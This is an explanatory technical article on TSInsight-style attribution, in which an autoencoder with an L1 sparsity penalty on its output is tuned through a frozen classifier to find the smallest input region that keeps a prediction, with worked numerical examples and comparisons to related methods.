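# Finding the smallest input region a classifier needs by putting a sparsity penalty on an autoencoder's output

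## What does it mean to find the smallest part of an input that keeps a prediction?

A classifier is a function, usually a neural network, that takes an input such as an image or a sensor recording and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of classes. Its prediction is the class with the highest probability. The output doesn't show which parts of the input led to the prediction, and much of the research on explaining neural networks is about identifying those parts afterwards. One approach is to look for a small part of the input that is enough by itself to produce the same prediction. One way to find it is to place a second network, an autoencoder, in front of the classifier and train it to pass on as little signal as possible while the classifier's answer stays correct.

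Suppose a machine has three sensors, for pressure, temperature and torque, and each gives 50 readings in a row. The recording is a table of 150 *entries*, each holding the value of one channel at one time step. (In an image, an entry is a pixel value.) A single torque reading shoots up, and a classifier labels the whole recording anomalous. Which of the 150 entries did the classifier need to give that label? *TSInsight* (Siddiqui, Mercier and colleagues, 2021) uses synthetic data of this kind, in which the only anomalies are isolated spikes. In the example shown in the paper, every explanation method compared found the spike.

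To keep its prediction, the classifier may need a few ordinary readings as well as the spike, because a reading is a spike only in comparison with ordinary ones. For a photograph or a heart trace, nobody knows beforehand what the smallest sufficient part is.

### Classifier, attribution, autoencoder

Training adjusts a classifier's weights to make a loss small. The usual loss for classification is the *cross-entropy loss*, which for one example is −log p, where p is the probability the classifier gives to the right class and log is the natural logarithm. The loss is about 0.11 when p = 0.9, 0.69 when p = 0.5, and 4.6 when p = 0.01. We can also use calculus to compute how the loss changes with the input, which lets us train another network that produces the classifier's input while the classifier stays *frozen*, with its weights fixed.

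An *attribution* gives each entry of an input a score for how much that entry mattered to a prediction. People usually draw it as a heat map over the image or time series.

An *autoencoder* consists of an encoder, which turns the input x into an internal code, and a decoder, which turns the code into the *decoded output* z, a signal with the same shape as x. Ordinary training makes z as close to x as possible. Because z has the shape of an input, the classifier can take it in place of x, and if most of z is close to zero, the sizes of its entries can also serve as an attribution, which is how Siddiqui and colleagues use them.

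### Three measures of size

"Small" needs a measure, and three are in common use. Take a decoded output with five entries:

z = (0, 3, 0, −4, 0)

For a vector whose non-zero entries have absolute values 3 and 4, the *L0 count* is the number of non-zero entries, 2. The *L1 norm* is the sum of the absolute values, 3 + 4 = 7. The *L2 norm* is the square root of the sum of the squares, √(9 + 16) = 5.

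Only the L0 count measures how many entries remain. Halving every value in z lowers the L1 norm to 3.5 and the L2 norm to 2.5, though two nonzero entries are still there. But the L0 count changes only in whole steps, so it gives gradient-based training no useful gradient. *Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers* (Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) first states its problem with a hard limit on the L0 count, then replaces the limit with an L1 penalty because nobody can compute the exact version efficiently for inputs of realistic size. The autoencoder method makes the same replacement, and uses the L2 norm of x − z to measure how far the decoded output is from the input.

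### Sufficient regions and what fills the gaps

A set of input entries is a *sufficient region* for a prediction if the classifier still predicts the same class when the values of all the other entries are replaced. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (Dabkowski and Gal, 2017) gives an example from a photograph of seals. The remaining region shows only part of a face with whiskers, which even a person would struggle to recognise, but the classifier is still more than 90% confident that it is a seal.

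The definition doesn't specify the "other values". Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, point out that most models need a value for every feature to make a prediction, so an explanation method has to simulate a feature's absence. They count 26 existing methods that do this, in ways that range from replacing features with zeros to retraining a separate model for each subset of features.

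The usual tool is a *mask* m, which holds a number between 0 and 1 for each entry. The classifier receives

x′ = m · x + (1 − m) · b

with the multiplication done entry by entry. Where m is 1 the original value stays; where m is 0 the *baseline value* b replaces it.

A toy classifier shows how much hangs on b. Suppose that it labels a recording anomalous whenever two neighbouring readings differ by more than 2, and give it the recording (5, 5, 9, 5, 5). The third reading is the spike. Now keep a single entry and fill the other four in different ways:

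| What fills the removed entries | Only the spike kept | Only the first reading kept |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | (0, 0, 9, 0, 0): anomalous | (5, 0, 0, 0, 0): anomalous |
| The usual level, 5 | (5, 5, 9, 5, 5): anomalous | (5, 5, 5, 5, 5): normal |
| The nearest kept value | (9, 9, 9, 9, 9): normal | (5, 5, 5, 5, 5): normal |

If zeros replace the removed readings, an ordinary reading of 5 is sufficient on its own, just as the spike is, because the zeros around it create a jump that wasn't in the recording. With the usual level as the fill, only the spike is sufficient. With the nearest kept value, neither is. The spike and a reading next to it are sufficient together under any fill, because they preserve the jump between 5 and 9. So whether the smallest region has one entry or two depends on the choice of fill, which has nothing to do with the classifier.

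People who design time-series methods know this problem. *CoLaX* (2026) fills removed stretches by linear interpolation to avoid artificial spikes where a kept stretch meets a removed one. Another remedy is to shift and scale the data so that its average is zero, as in many public time-series datasets. The first row of the table then becomes something like the second.

That has limited benefit, because a classifier can come to associate the fill value itself with a class. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, looked for this effect on four standardised datasets. They replaced entries in order of attributed importance, then in the reverse order, and scored how much more the first order lowered the probability of the class. On FordA, a two-class set of recordings from a car subsystem, one of their two networks had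 an average score of 0.205 when the fill was zero and the attribution method blanked out one feature at a time. Their correction for differences between classes reduced this to −0.001. Together, these figures imply a score of about 0.41 for one class and about zero for the other. For half the recordings, then, it made almost no difference which entries the zeros replaced, so we would learn little about them from a sufficiency test with that fill.

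Images offer more ways to fill the removed region, but each has a defect. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, consider a constant colour, random noise and blur. A constant colour is a feature too. Dabkowski and Gal note that a green fill may suggest grass, and grass may suggest a giraffe. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) makes the same point about black pixels, which "are themselves features". Blur barely changes a seashore or a mountain range. A generative model can fill the gap with something plausible, but Kolek and colleagues decline to use one. If the model always paints a car when the image contains a traffic light, the car could be missing from the explanation either because it was unimportant or because the model could supply it.

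In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) tested a range of fills for removed pixels against two requirements: a fill should remove information, and it should leave an image reasonably similar to those the classifier was trained on. None of the existing fills met both. On images made entirely of fill, where an ideal fill would make all classes about equally likely, the classifier confidently predicted particular classes for most of the fills. They also proved that, even for a linear model, the attribution methods that score best when zeros replace the removed entries differ from those that score best when uniform noise disturbs them.

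Since no fill is neutral, a careful definition names the one it uses. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, sort the possibilities into three kinds:

- A *baseline* sufficient region keeps the predicted class when one fixed set of values fills the rest.
- A *probabilistic* one keeps it with at least a stated probability when the fill comes from a distribution, such as that of the data.
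- A *robust* one keeps it for every fill within a stated distance of the original input.

In the toy recording, the spike alone is robust as long as the other readings can move by less than 2. If they can move by 2, they can rise to 7, which is close enough to 9 for the jump to disappear, so the region needs a second entry.

If the classifier gives the same class to an input made entirely of baseline values, the empty region is sufficient and there is nothing to find. The toy classifier labels five zeros normal, so no part of a flat recording is needed to keep it "normal". Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, designed their search to return no region in such cases, reasoning that a default decision is not due to anything in particular in the input. Asking which part of the input keeps a prediction therefore makes much more sense when the prediction is an anomaly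 than when it is "normal".

### Why smallness has to come in

At the other extreme, the region is the whole input. No entries need filling, so the classifier receives the same input as before and its prediction cannot change. The whole input is therefore a sufficient region for every classifier, prediction and choice of fill. But a region of all 150 readings doesn't help an engineer decide where to look, which is the reason Siddiqui and colleagues give for wanting the smallest region possible.

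Training will not find a small region unprompted. Bassan and colleagues observe that a network trained only to predict well and to pick out sufficient regions tends towards large ones, because a larger set of entries is more likely to suffice. They therefore add an L1 penalty on the network's selection. (Smallness itself has two senses, a region from which nothing can be dropped and a region with the fewest entries of all, and the first can be a good deal larger than the second.)

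### The central idea

In the autoencoder method, an autoencoder receives the input x and produces z, which goes to the frozen classifier in place of x. The training loss rises with the L1 norm of z, which encourages a small region, and falls as the classifier puts more probability on the right class. Reproducing an entry that makes no difference to the classifier only adds to the loss, so training should drive that entry towards zero. An entry that the prediction depends on can stay if it improves the classification enough to offset the penalty. Readers then take what is left in z to be the part of the input that the prediction depended on. Palacio and colleagues (2018), in *What do Deep Networks Like to See?*, had already tuned an autoencoder through a frozen classifier without a sparsity penalty. Siddiqui and colleagues added the penalty, along with a term that keeps z aligned with x.

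This method uses zero as its baseline, although nobody chooses that value explicitly. The L1 penalty pushes the decoder's outputs toward zero, so any entry the decoder leaves out reaches the classifier as zero. The region it finds is therefore sufficient with respect to a zero baseline, not in general. The method also departs from the definition of a sufficient region, which keeps its entries at their original values, because the decoder can change them, for example by outputting 3 where the input had 4.

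Siddiqui and colleagues make two claims for the result. The first is that the autoencoder preserves what is important for the prediction and suppresses what is irrelevant. Evidence against this would be that it kept entries the classifier could do without, or removed entries the classifier had used. The second claim is that the method aims for the least complex explanation, meaning the one that takes up the least of the input. If a smaller region with the same fill kept the same prediction, the method would have missed this aim. The two claims can conflict. If a recording contains two spikes and each alone is enough for the classifier to predict "anomalous", both are relevant, but the simplest explanation contains only one.

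## How is the autoencoder trained, step by step?

The training procedure grew out of an experiment on photographs. In *What do Deep Networks Like to See?*, Palacio, Folz and colleagues (2018) tried to measure how much of an image a classifier takes in by examining how a tuned autoencoder changed the image.

### Tuning a decoder through a frozen classifier

Palacio and colleagues began with SegNet, a network designed to divide an image into labelled areas. Its encoder shrinks the image in stages, keeping only the largest value in each small patch, and its decoder enlarges the result. The decoder also receives the original positions of those values, so it can put details back in the right place even though the smallest internal map is 1/32 the size of the input.

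They trained SegNet to copy about 92 million Flickr photographs. This stage used no class labels, and no photograph had to appear twice. For comparison, they trained a second SegNet on ImageNet, a much smaller collection of labelled photographs, until it had processed about as many images. The second network's learning was less stable, and its error on new images was higher.

Next they tried the copies on five existing image classifiers. One of these, ResNet-50, correctly classified 74.02% of ImageNet's original validation images and 71.19% of SegNet's copies. The copies differ very little from the originals, so ResNet-50 must have been using some fine detail that SegNet lost.

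Next, the researchers tuned the decoder while keeping the encoder and the classifier fixed. They passed each image through the autoencoder and then the classifier, and adjusted the decoder's weights to lower the cross-entropy loss. ResNet-50 reached 74.94% accuracy on reconstructions from the tuned autoencoder, slightly higher than on the original images. Three of the other four classifiers also did better on their tuned reconstructions, while Inception v3 did 0.41 points worse.

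The tuned decoders visibly changed the pictures. Tuning on AlexNet gave them a pink hue, and tuning on Inception v3 gave them a yellow-brown tint. Tuning on AlexNet or ResNet-50 also added a fine checkerboard pattern to every picture. Tuning on VGG-16 changed the pictures least.

Palacio and colleagues then gave each classifier the copies they had tuned for another. ResNet-50 scored 73.00% on copies tuned for VGG-16, nearly as high as on the originals. But VGG-16 scored 7.10% on copies tuned for ResNet-50, compared with 71.35% on the originals. They concluded that VGG-16 uses more of an image than ResNet-50 does, and that ResNet-50 may use 10% of its input or less.

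The 10% figure is doubtful because it appears to come from VGG-16's accuracy, which fell to a tenth of its usual level, and a ratio of accuracies doesn't measure a share of the image. Inception v3 scored 72.49% on the same copies, so they still contained most of the information a classifier needs to recognise the objects. VGG-16 may have failed because the checkerboard interfered with its predictions.

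In a blog post explaining the paper *What do Deep Networks Like to See?* (2018), Palacio argues that the checkerboard isn't a flaw in the decoder's design. SegNet doesn't use the enlarging operation known for such patterns, the pattern is absent before tuning, and it hardly appears after tuning on VGG-16 or Inception v3. Where it does appear, certain pixel positions have about the same value whatever the photograph shows. A constant value carries no information about the class, so Palacio infers that the classifier doesn't need what those pixels originally held. He also agrees with critics that the gain in accuracy comes from the tuned decoder, since it is the only part that changes.

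This reveals something about a classifier in general, but it doesn't pick out a region of any particular image, because the checkerboard covers the whole picture and hardly depends on what is in it. The classification loss doesn't isolate a region either. Suppose a classifier uses only the third of five readings, and the input is (5, 5, 9, 5, 5). The outputs (5, 5, 9, 5, 5), (0, 0, 9, 0, 0) and (7, 7, 9, 7, 7) then have the same classification loss. Training doesn't favor the one with zeros, so an entry that the classifier doesn't use can keep its value or drift to another. For the output to show a region, the loss has to penalize nonzero entries.

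### The steps in TSInsight

Siddiqui and colleagues add that price and apply the method to time series. Their procedure runs as follows.

1. Train a classifier on labelled recordings, using the cross-entropy loss and a small penalty on the squares of its weights.
2. Train a plain autoencoder on the same kind of recordings, using the squared distance between the input x and the decoded output z as the loss.
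3. Stack the two, so that the classifier receives z in place of x.
4. Freeze the classifier's weights.
5. Tune the encoder and the decoder together with a new loss, which includes the sparsity term.

Step 2 trains a plain autoencoder so that step 5 starts with z close to x and the classifier doing reasonably well on z. Tuning then only has to learn what can be removed. If step 5 started from random weights, the autoencoder would send the classifier signals unlike anything in its training data, and the gradients would be a poor guide to improving them.

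Step 5 also differs from the experiment on photographs, where only the decoder changed. Siddiqui and colleagues argue that tuning the decoder alone changes the output without teaching the network to compress the signal, and that the encoder should adapt too so it can focus on the important features.

Folz, Palacio and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Defense based on Structure-to-Signal Autoencoders* that an encoder trained without labels and then frozen produces a code that is "entirely class-agnostic". The code of a dog photograph still contains the dog, but the encoder has not been trained to favour details that separate dogs from cats. An encoder that is also trained with labels, as here, can learn to recognise classes by itself. In the extreme case, the autoencoder would do the classification and pass on a simple signal that triggers the right answer. What remained in z would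 then reflect how the autoencoder classified the recording, and only indirectly how the classifier did. The reconstruction term works against this by keeping z close to x.

### The full objective

Write E for the encoder and D for the decoder, with weights W_E and W_D, and Φ for the frozen classifier. The decoded output is z = D(E(x)). For N training examples, each an input x with its label y, tuning looks for the encoder and decoder weights that minimise

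(1/N) Σ [ L(Φ(z), y) + γ ‖x − z‖₂² + β ‖z‖₁ ] + λ ( ‖W_E‖₂² + ‖W_D‖₂² )

- L(Φ(z), y) is the *classification term*, the cross-entropy loss on the decoded output, which rewards the right class.
- γ ‖x − z‖₂² is the *reconstruction term*. It adds up the squared differences between input and output, entry by entry, and so ties each entry of z to the entry at the same place in x.
- β ‖z‖₁ is the *sparsity term*, the L1 norm of the output. It makes every non-zero entry cost something, in proportion to its size.
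- The last part, with the weight λ, is *weight decay*. It keeps the encoder's and decoder's weights small, which is a common precaution against fitting the training data too closely. It has no direct bearing on how many entries survive.

In each round of training, the first three terms each contribute a gradient for every entry of z. Backpropagation through the frozen classifier gives the classification term's gradient, and the other two are computed directly from x and z. The three gradients are summed and backpropagated through the decoder and then the encoder to update their weights. If β and γ are both zero, only the classification term and weight decay remain, which is why Siddiqui and colleagues call the older method a special case of theirs.

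A small invented example shows how the terms pull against one another. Let the input be (0.2, 3, −0.2, 0.1), a spike among small fluctuations. The classifier gives "anomalous", the right answer, a probability of 0.9 if there is a spike anywhere and 0.01 if there isn't. Set γ to 1 and β to 0.5. (This β is far larger than any that Siddiqui and colleagues used, but it makes the effect easy to see.)

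| Decoded output | Classification term | Reconstruction term | Sparsity term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 3, −0.2, 0.1), a perfect copy | 0.11 | 0 | 1.75 | 1.86 |
| (0, 3, 0, 0), only the spike | 0.11 | 0.09 | 1.50 | 1.70 |
| (0, 0, 3, 0), the spike moved one place | 0.11 | 19.29 | 1.50 | 20.90 |
| (0, 0, 0, 0), nothing | 4.61 | 9.09 | 0 | 13.70 |

Of these four outputs, the one with only the spike has the lowest sum. Without the sparsity term, the perfect copy would have the lowest sum. Without the reconstruction term, the spike in its proper place and the displaced spike would both have a sum of 1.61, so training would not favor one over the other.

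The label y in the classification term is the true label from the dataset, which isn't always the class the classifier predicted for x. If the classifier gets a recording wrong, the loss pushes the autoencoder to change the signal until the classifier gets it right, so the resulting signal supports a class the classifier didn't predict for the original. This is rare for a very accurate classifier, but the one for the Electric Devices dataset of household electricity recordings was wrong about a third of the time. Replacing y with the classifier's own prediction would avoid the problem and better fit Siddiqui and colleagues' stated goal of finding the sparsest attribution that retains the prediction.

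### Which terms does the method need?

Siddiqui and colleagues support their choice of terms with a five-panel figure. It works as an informal ablation, a comparison in which researchers leave out parts of a method to see what each contributes. The example comes from the forest cover dataset, which they adapted from terrain measurements. One type of forest counts as normal and a much rarer type as an anomaly. According to Mercier's doctoral thesis *TimeFrame* (2023), which includes TSInsight as a chapter, each example has 50 steps and 10 channels, so the autoencoder has 500 entries to keep or erase.

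| Panel | Terms in the loss | What Siddiqui and colleagues observe |
|---|---|---|
| a | none; this is the original input | the signal contains an anomaly |
| b | reconstruction only | the autoencoder reproduces the input |
| c | classification only | the anomaly is there, but spatial information is lost |
| d | classification and sparsity | the output no longer lines up with the input |
| e | classification, sparsity and reconstruction | the output is sparse and lines up with the input |

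Panel c shows the approach of Palacio and colleagues applied to a time series. Siddiqui and colleagues found the result disappointing and add that results get worse as datasets become more complex. In their 2020 preprint, they wrote that the output gave no useful insight into which points caused the prediction. They softened this a little in the 2021 version, granting that the network reproduced the anomaly and objecting only that its position was lost. That is still a serious defect in an attribution, because an engineer who wants to know when a fault occurred needs the position of the spike.

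The invented example would lead us to expect the misalignment in panel d. Many time-series classifiers apply the same small filters at every step and respond to a spike in much the same way wherever it occurs. Without a reconstruction term, nothing else in the loss fixes the spike's position.

The comparison is weak evidence because it is a single example from one dataset, judged by eye. Panel c may also be unfair to the older method. The equation Siddiqui and colleagues cite for that method tunes both the encoder and the decoder, but Palacio and colleagues got their best results by tuning only the decoder.

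A more important comparison, with reconstruction and sparsity but no classifier, is missing. In the invented example, those two terms would total 1.59 for the spike alone, less than for the perfect copy (1.75) or the empty output (9.09). The loss would therefore favor the spike even without a classifier, simply because the spike is large. So a sparse, well-aligned output like the one in panel e is not enough to show that the classifier determined what the autoencoder kept. The output would also have to differ from what the same autoencoder produces without the classification term.

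### Reading the output as an attribution

After tuning, the autoencoder receives a recording and returns z, and the absolute values of z's entries serve as the attribution. Ignoring the sign makes sense because recordings also have negative values, and a deep trough can matter as much as a high peak.

This score mixes an entry's importance with its size. The reconstruction term keeps each surviving entry near its original value, so a large reading that survives gets a large score even if a smaller one contributed more to the prediction. An entry whose original value is near zero will usually score low, even if it is important. For example, a heart trace may be abnormal because the signal is flat where there should be a beat, but both the reconstruction term and the sparsity term keep that flat stretch near zero. An attribution that measures how the prediction changes when an entry changes,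 such as one based on the classifier's gradient, doesn't have this particular limitation.

What z explains also depends on the data used for tuning. Siddiqui and colleagues describe two options, one of which is to tune on a whole dataset. This turns the autoencoder into a general filter that has learned what the classifier tends to need from recordings of this kind, so a new recording takes only a single pass through the network. They present dataset-wide tuning as an advantage over most other attribution methods, which process one input at a time, because the filter can draw on regularities across the dataset. But the loss is averaged over all the examples. If one recording gets its label because of a feature that no other recording shares, removing that feature barely raises the average, so the filter may suppress it even though it determined the label.

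The other option is to tune the autoencoder on a single input. The sum in the objective then has one example, and the result applies only to that recording. With so many weights and only one signal to produce, the autoencoder could come close to producing any z, so this amounts to searching for the best z directly. It can pick up the oddity that the general filter misses, but it requires retraining for every recording, and other recordings constrain the result only through what the autoencoder retains from step 2.

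The two options therefore serve different purposes. Suppose a classifier relies on torque in most anomalous recordings but on temperature in one. The general filter might keep torque readings in every recording. This would describe the classifier's usual behavior fairly well, but it would be a poor explanation of the one prediction based on temperature.

### Where training runs into trouble

The weights γ and β have no natural values, and Siddiqui and colleagues found that setting them by hand worked better than setting them automatically from the classifier's gradients. They rule out the usual grid search, which tries many combinations and keeps the one with the best score, because there is no suitable score. A larger β makes the output easier to interpret but lowers the classifier's accuracy, and they know of no good way to say how much accuracy a given gain in clarity is worth. They call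 the difficulty of choosing the weights a major limitation of the method.

The form of the loss makes this problem worse. As written, the reconstruction and sparsity terms are sums over all entries, while the classification term is a single number per recording. The datasets in the study range from 150 to 5,600 entries per recording, so the same β can weigh far more heavily on one dataset than on another. The researchers' chosen values of β range from 0.00001 to 0.001, a factor of 100. The size of the surviving region depends on the classifier and also on β, which a person chose by looking at results.

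Siddiqui and colleagues report that in many cases the network did not converge, meaning that the loss never settled at a low value. To find out why, they examined the *loss landscape*, the way the loss changes as the weights move away from their trained values. They changed the weights along two random directions and computed the loss on a grid of points around the trained values. For the classifier alone, the surface was close to a smooth bowl. With the autoencoder in front, the surface was high and almost flat, except for a kink at the trained values. Where the surface is flat, the gradient gives little information about how to lower the loss, and training can easily miss a narrow dip.

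The picture is consistent with the failures, but it can't establish their cause. Two random directions are a tiny sample of the ways a network's weights can change. The two surfaces also concern different weights, the classifier's in one case and the autoencoder's in the other. A random change to an autoencoder's weights soon makes its output unlike anything in the classifier's training data, so a high plateau isn't surprising.

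Siddiqui and colleagues add that Palacio and colleagues met the same obstacle, failing to tune a complete autoencoder and tuning only the decoder instead. Palacio and colleagues describe this more mildly, writing that gradients can update the encoder, the decoder or both, and that updating only the decoder gave the best results. TSInsight attempts to tune both halves, which looks harder on either account.

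The amount of training data may also affect how reliably the tuning works. SegNet learned to copy images from 92 million photographs before tuning, and it did worse when it learned from ImageNet alone. Mercier lists between 624 and 107,110 training recordings per dataset for the eight datasets in the TSInsight study. An autoencoder trained on 624 recordings is probably a worse starting point, though nobody seems to have tested whether more data would make the tuning more reliable. Mercier's thesis, which came two years after the journal article, presents the method with the same objective, hand tuning and failures to converge.

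### Sparsity in the output and sparsity in the code

TSInsight applies the sparsity penalty to the autoencoder's output, whereas a *sparse autoencoder* applies it to the internal code between encoder and decoder. In a sparse autoencoder, only a few of the code's values may be active for any one input, and these show which learned patterns make up the recording. The decoded output can still be a complete and faithful copy. TSInsight lets the code be dense, and its sparse output shows which entries of the recording are left.

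A *contractive autoencoder* instead penalises the encoder's sensitivity to its input. Its loss includes the size of the encoder's *Jacobian*, the table of derivatives that records how much each value in the code changes when each input entry changes slightly. Small derivatives keep the code stable under a little noise, but they don't push any values to zero. An autoencoder that returned 5 for every output entry, whatever the input, would have a Jacobian of zero and no sparsity. The unchanging pixels of the checkerboard are a real example of output that doesn't depend on the input but isn't zero.

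TSInsight's autoencoder becomes less sensitive to its input, even though TSInsight doesn't penalise derivatives. On the forest cover test data, Siddiqui and colleagues computed the singular values of the whole autoencoder's average Jacobian, which measure how strongly the output responds to input changes in different directions. Most were close to zero, so a small change to the input in most directions has almost no effect on what the classifier receives. This is expected when the autoencoder erases entries, because an output entry that is always zero can't respond to changes in the input.

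Sparse autoencoders have become a widely used tool for studying the internal states of large models, and by 2026 researchers were also applying them to time series. The 2021 article's claim that sparsity in the code is "not useful for interpretability" is therefore out of date.

*TimeSAE* (Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) uses a setup very similar to TSInsight's. An autoencoder processes the recording, and its decoded output goes to a model that is already trained. But the penalty counts the active values in the code, each of which stands for a learned pattern called a concept. The decoded output is still a full time series, close to those the model was trained on, so the model never receives a recording full of zeros. Another term penalises any difference between the model's predictions on the original and on the decoded output. This term uses the model's own prediction, so it avoids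 TSInsight's problem with wrongly classified recordings.

Oublal and colleagues tested the parts of TimeSAE's loss on synthetic data in which the important entries are known, using a score that is 1 when an explanation ranks those entries perfectly. A plain sparse autoencoder, trained only to copy its input with a sparse code, scored 0.521, and the full method scored 0.741. Removing only the term that compares the model's outputs lowered the score to 0.531. A sparse code by itself therefore did not explain the model well, and most of the improvement depended on tying the autoencoder to the model's output, as TSInsight also does. It is still unclear whether sparsity in the code or in the autoencoder's output gives better explanations, because Oublal and colleagues compared TimeSAE with eleven other methods but not with TSInsight.

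Liu and Xie (2026), in *TSAE*, train a sparse autoencoder to reconstruct the hidden states of a frozen forecasting model rather than the original recording. The code has 2,048 possible features for each short segment of a series, and about 200 to 250 were active at once in their main comparison. Some features correspond to things a person can recognise. On a dataset of electricity transformer readings, two features tracked the steepness of the signal, with correlations of 0.74 and 0.72, and two others tracked the volatility of a single variable, each with a correlation of 0.60.

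To check whether the forecasts depended on such features, Liu and Xie deleted one at a time and had the model forecast from what was left. On three datasets, deleting a feature that tracked a pattern across several variables moved the forecast 2.0 to 2.4 times as much as deleting a comparison feature that was active about as often. Features tied to a single variable gave less consistent results, with ratios of 2.97, 1.06 and 1.30. Liu and Xie had picked the features for their strong correlations, and they describe the examples as illustrations. Even so, a feature that tracks steepness provides information about a forecasting model that no selection of input entries could, because steepness is a relation between readings.

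## Why does an L1 penalty erase some parts of the output and keep others?

Whether an entry disappears from TSInsight's decoded output depends on the weights β and γ, the entry's original size, and how much the classifier's loss would rise without it. A short formula combines these factors for a single recording.

### The slope at zero

If we leave the classifier out for now, the reconstruction term γ(x − z)² pulls each output entry z towards its input value x, and the penalty pulls it towards zero. With the L1 penalty β|z|, the pull towards zero stays at β however small z gets. With a squared L2 penalty βz², the pull is 2β|z|, which weakens as z shrinks. If β is 0.5 and z is 0.01, the L1 pull is still 0.5, while the squared L2 pull is only 0.01.

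When z is close to zero, the reconstruction term pulls z back towards x with a strength of about 2γ|x|. The squared penalty's pull towards zero weakens as z shrinks, so z stops short of zero unless x is itself zero. The L1 penalty's pull stays at β, so z reaches exactly zero if β is at least 2γ|x|. The best output under the squared penalty is γx/(γ + β), which scales every value down by the same proportion. The rule for the L1 penalty, called *soft-thresholding*, moves x towards zero by β/(2γ), or sets it to exactly zero if |x| is no larger than that.

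The recording (0.2, 3, −0.2, 0.1) from the earlier example, with γ = 1 and β = 0.5, shows the difference:

| Penalty | Best output without a classifier |
|---|---|
| Squared L2 | (0.13, 2.00, −0.13, 0.07) |
| L1 | (0, 2.75, 0, 0) |

The L1 penalty leaves a single spike, slightly lower than in the input. If the classifier still gives "anomalous" a probability of 0.9, the full loss for this output is 1.63, compared with 1.70 for the spike at its original height.

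Bach, Jenatton and colleagues (2011), in *Optimization with Sparsity-Inducing Penalties*, describe the same effect in statistical models, where the L1 norm sets some coefficients exactly to zero and the strength of the penalty determines how many. Because |z| has a corner at zero, it has no single slope there. *Introduction to Regularization and Learning Methods for Inverse Problems* (2025) gives the standard solution, which is to count any number from −1 to 1 as a slope of |z| at zero. Zero is then the best value if one of those slopes balances the other terms.

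Ordinary gradient training doesn't reach these exact zeros. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) describes two ways to minimise a loss with an L1 penalty. Subgradient descent takes a step against the sign of each value, while the proximal method applies soft-thresholding after each step. Suppose z is 0.003 and the penalty moves it by 0.01 per step. Subgradient descent takes z to −0.007, then back to 0.003, and keeps alternating. Soft-thresholding sets z to zero, where it stays. An autoencoder trained with ordinary gradients therefore returns values near zero, so counting the surviving entries requires a cutoff.

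### The best output for one recording

Now put the classifier back, and suppose that every entry of z can take any value, with no autoencoder to restrict it. For one recording x, the problem is to minimise

L(Φ(z), y) + γ ‖x − z‖₂² + β ‖z‖₁

which is the full objective without the averaging over recordings and the weight decay. Let g_i be the slope of the classification term at entry i, measured at the finished output z. A negative g_i means that raising the entry would make the right class more probable.

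If z_i is not zero at the minimum, the slopes of the three terms must cancel:

g_i + 2γ(z_i − x_i) + β·sign(z_i) = 0

Solving for z_i gives

z_i = x_i − (g_i + β·sign(z_i)) / (2γ)

If z_i is zero, a number s between −1 and 1 replaces the sign, and the condition becomes g_i − 2γx_i + βs = 0. A suitable s exists only if the other two terms add up to no more than β in size. So z_i is zero exactly when

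|2γx_i − g_i| ≤ β

*Machine Learning Optimization Algorithms & Portfolio Allocation* (2019) derives the same rule in general form, soft-thresholding the total pull, here 2γx_i − g_i, by β and then dividing by 2γ. A neural network's loss can have many local minima, and the rule holds at each of them.

If the classifier ignores an entry, g_i is zero and the condition reduces to |x_i| ≤ β/(2γ), which doesn't depend on the classifier. The penalty therefore erases an ignored entry only if it is small. Large ignored entries remain in the output even though they are irrelevant to the classifier.

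An entry's relevance affects whether it is kept only through g_i, which also depends on how confident the classifier is. The slope of the cross-entropy loss contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the classifier gives the right class. When p is almost 1, the slope is almost zero at every entry, including those the prediction depends on. Mercier proves the corresponding result for gradients of the classifier's output, which vanish when a probability reaches 0 or 1. So when the classifier is nearly certain of a recording's label, the classification term barely protects relevant entries at first. It protects them more as the penalty shrinks them and the classifier becomes less confident.

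### Four entries, worked through

Let the input be x = (3, 2, 1, 0.1). The classifier computes the score 2x₂ + x₃ and turns it into a probability with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)). The score is 5, so the probability of the right class is 0.993. The classifier uses only the second and third entries, so an ideal explanation would show the 2, perhaps with the 1, and leave out the 3.

In the first case, γ = 0 and β = 0.2, so there is no reconstruction term. Raising the second entry lowers the classification loss at a rate of 2(1 − p) and raises the penalty at a rate of 0.2. These rates are equal when p = 0.9, which requires a score of 2.20 and so a second entry of 1.10. At that point, raising the third entry would lower the classification loss at a rate of only 0.1 while raising the penalty at a rate of 0.2, so the third entry stays at zero. The output is (0, 1.10, 0, 0).

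The calculation didn't use x, so every input with the same label has the same best output, even if that output looks like a good explanation for some of them. For example, the input (3, 0, 1, 0.1) has a zero in its second entry, and the classifier reaches a probability of 0.73 from the third entry alone. The best output is still (0, 1.10, 0, 0), which erases the evidence in the third entry and adds evidence in the second that the recording doesn't contain. A weaker penalty makes the added entry larger, raising it to 4.95 at β = 0.0001.

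Real classifiers behave similarly when the input is free to change. Using the synthetic machine data, Mercier started with random noise that the classifier gave an 8.34% probability of being anomalous. He then changed the noise over 1,000 gradient steps to raise that probability, without a sparsity or reconstruction term. The probability reached 99.88%, and spikes appeared in the series.

Now add a weak reconstruction term, with γ = 0.05 and β = 0.2. The second and third entries affect each other through the probability, so we have to solve for them together. At the solution the probability is 0.93, and the pulls on each entry are:

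| Entry | Input | Pull from reconstruction, 2γx_i | Pull from classifier, −g_i | Total | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, ignored | 3 | 0.300 | 0 | 0.300 | 1.00 |
| 2, used | 2 | 0.200 | 0.132 | 0.332 | 1.32 |
| 3, used | 1 | 0.100 | 0.066 | 0.166 | 0 |
| 4, ignored | 0.1 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.010 | 0 |

An entry survives if its total pull exceeds 0.2. The large irrelevant entry survives purely because of its size, while the third entry is erased although the classifier uses it. Someone reading (1.00, 1.32, 0, 0) as an explanation would conclude that the first entry mattered nearly as much as the second and the third not at all.

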